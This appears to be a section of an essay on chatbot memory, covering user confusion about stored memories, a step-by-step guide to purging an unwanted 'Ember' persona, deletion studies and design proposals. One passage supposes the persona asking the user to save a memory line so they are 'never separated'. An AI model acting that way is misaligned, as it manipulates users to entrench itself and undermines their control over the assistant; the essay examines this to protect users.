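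Correcting the assistant in conversation may not be enough. In *Before Bringing It Up*, a user asked an AI companion for something iced to cool down, and its next reply still warned against cold drinks.

### What users understand

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT had stored about them, and they wanted memory to be easier to see and control.

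Some people don't know that memory carries over between conversations. Several participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that it lasted only within one chat window. Such users may open a new chat to "reset" an assistant that has got stuck. Someone trying to get away from Ember would probably do the same, and be puzzled to find Ember still there in the new chat.

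In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), one participant learned during the interview that assistants keep memories. Another said they never really noticed when an assistant saved something. A third thought that controls over what is shared between sessions would "probably be overwhelming", but still wanted a way to make the assistant forget health symptoms. This suggests offering a few strong controls for sensitive material rather than a separate switch for everything.

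Deletion causes confusion as well. *What should AI forget?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which users often misunderstood what deleting their data accomplishes.

Most of these are small interview studies, so they show how people misunderstand memory but not how common each mistake is. There seem to be no good figures on how often users open the memory page or edit it. There is also no direct test of whether ordinary users' edits change later replies. The closest evidence is a deletion test by Jarin and colleagues, which used scripted accounts.

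### Repairing the memory of Ember

Suppose that on Friday, ChatGPT signs its advice about the job offer "Ember". The user could repair the memory in seven steps:

1. **Test with memory off.** Ask the same question several times with memory and several times without it. ChatGPT's unpersonalised temporary chats suit this, and Gemini has a "Try without personalization" option that regenerates a reply. On Claude, the user should pause memory and avoid "Reset memory", which permanently deletes everything.
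2. **Save a copy.** Copy the memory text, the custom instructions and Tuesday's chat into a document. Users can't retrieve deleted ChatGPT chats even through support, according to OpenAI. The copy belongs outside the assistant, because ChatGPT's memory can also draw on files in its Library.
3. **Find every item that carries the persona.** Look for the name, pet names and claims of closeness in memory, instructions, project files and connected apps. Then ask specific questions, such as whom the user likes to consult about big decisions. A personalised temporary chat is best for this, because in an ordinary chat the questions could produce a new memory about Ember.
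4. **Remove or rewrite each item.** Delete "The assistant is Ember, who understands the user best." Change "The user likes to talk over big decisions with Ember" to "The user likes to talk over big decisions." Keep the entry about the job, with its cautions.
5. **Rebuild the summary.** Let the product rewrite it, then read the new version.
6. **Deal with the source chats.** Delete Tuesday's chat and any later ones in which Ember appeared, or keep them out of general memory.
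7. **Test again.** Repeat the questions from the first step in new conversations, since an open chat still contains Ember's earlier replies.

Step 6 is necessary because a deleted entry can come back. On Friday, the user deletes the Ember entry, and the summary no longer mentions Ember. Over the weekend, ChatGPT's background process draws on Tuesday's chat again and writes, "The user values Ember's view on big decisions." The deletion worked as OpenAI describes, because deleting a saved memory doesn't remove the same information from past conversations.

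I'd still delete the chats late in the process because deletion is permanent and the user would lose the early exchange about savings. Deleting a Gemini chat also deletes any documents and apps created in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. A user who already knows they don't want the chat can delete it before the next summary update. In ChatGPT, moving the chat into a project with project-only memory should keep Ember out of general chats while preserving the record.

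A connected app can restore the persona in the same way. If the user emailed themselves one of Ember's replies, the text may still be in Gmail. Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because either source can supply the information again.

A clean test the next day is weak evidence that the correction worked. Suppose that Tuesday's chat remains and each daily update has a 5% chance of restoring Ember. The memory would still be clean after one update 95% of the time, even though Ember would have about a 79% chance of returning within 30 updates. The user should therefore test again after a month.

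### What can survive deletion

Deleting both stored memories and chats may not stop an assistant from revealing what they contained, at least at first. Jarin and colleagues deleted both, waited 48 hours and asked about each fact again. The share of answers that revealed the right fact fell from 10.1% to 0.6% for Claude and from 10.3% to zero for Gemini, but only from 35.0% to 26.7% for ChatGPT and from 24.8% to 23.8% for Copilot. Some correct answers could have been guesses, but ChatGPT still revealed a visa approval and a history of ulcerative colitis.

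The results varied even within one product. In another set of accounts, where the facts had arrived in pasted text containing words such as "remember", Copilot's rate fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. Two days may also have been too short a wait. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and it may take up to 30 days to delete information derived from past chats after a user turns off the feature that draws on them. Gemini gave the researchers no working way to delete stored memories, so they only deleted its chats again, and the extra time may partly explain its improvement.

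An item can also leave traces in other items. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, studied this in Gemma 3 by recording which of the model's stored internal values belonged to each exchange in a conversation. Removing an exchange's values made the model reveal fewer deleted answers than telling it to forget did. However, an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange, possibly because the exchange had already influenced other values that remained.

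Stored text can have the same problem. If Ember persuaded the user to stop worrying about money, memory might contain "The user is comfortable living without savings." A search for "Ember" would miss that entry, which could still make advice on the job offer less cautious. The user therefore needs to reread every entry written since Tuesday.

### Strengthening a persona on purpose

Editing also lets a user strengthen Ember, for example by changing the entry to "You are always Ember. Never mention savings." They could also move Ember to Gemini, which Google says accepts a ZIP file of a user's whole chat history from another assistant. That file would include the conversation from the original evening.

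There are good reasons to allow such edits. Willison wanted a project in which a pangolin taught him woodworking and remembered their earlier conversations, without appearing in his other chats. Participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) built their own support chatbots. One wanted to keep every memory, while another wanted to block some and restore them later, because people's willingness to revisit the past changes with their emotional state. A ban would also achieve little, because a determined user can paste the same text into every new chat.

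An edit is explicit, unlike the original persona shift, but the persona may have suggested it. Ember could ask the user to save a line so that the two of them are never separated, and the change would look like a free choice in the edit history. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes companion products that store their own conclusions about the user and the relationship, which may be wrong and which the user never confirmed. One of these, Miru, keeps "persona records" of how the relationship has developed.

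It seems best to let users edit memory without giving their edits more authority than a chat message. If an assistant would still mention savings after a user typed "never mention savings" in a chat, it should also mention them when the same words appear in memory. This takes some care if memory sits in the system prompt, where the sentence may carry more weight. Labelling the entry as the user's preference would help.

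### Histories, expiry dates, links and notices

Version history is the most useful of these for undoing a change. It could show that the Ember line entered memory on Tuesday night and let the user restore Monday's wording. Restoring all of Monday's memory would also remove what was stored about the job dispute, so each entry needs its own history. The product must also prevent the model from reading old versions, or it could still read the deleted line.

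Expiry dates work even for people who never open the memory page. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Even three months is a long time to keep a character that the assistant played for one evening. In Claude, memories made from a chat remain after the chat expires, so they would need their own expiry dates.

How a system chooses which memories expire matters as much as how long it keeps them. *A Life of Its Own* describes Ombre Brain, a memory component whose memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. It archives faded memories instead of erasing them. Under these rules, the evening with Ember would probably outlast a practical conversation about notice periods. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* recommends separating temporary states from recurring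 preferences and letting users set retention periods. The record of Tuesday's low mood could then expire within days, while the record of a lasting need for plain wording stayed.

Source links help a user find the chat a memory came from. Claude's citations link to old conversations and include an option to delete them. Claude also shows its searches as steps, which Willison welcomed as an answer to his complaint about ChatGPT. But OpenAI says its Sources feature may not show every factor behind a response, and Google warns that Gemini's "Your saved info" label is occasionally wrong.

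An influence notice would tell the user which memory changed the reply. Gemini users can already ask "Did you use any info from past chats", according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). But the answer is also generated text, so it could be wrong.

A more reliable notice would compare replies written with and without the memory. Gemini's "Try without personalization" does this for all personal information at once. A product could offer the same option for a single entry, so the user could read the advice about the job offer with and without the Ember line. A single pair of replies would prove little, so the product would need to generate several of each.
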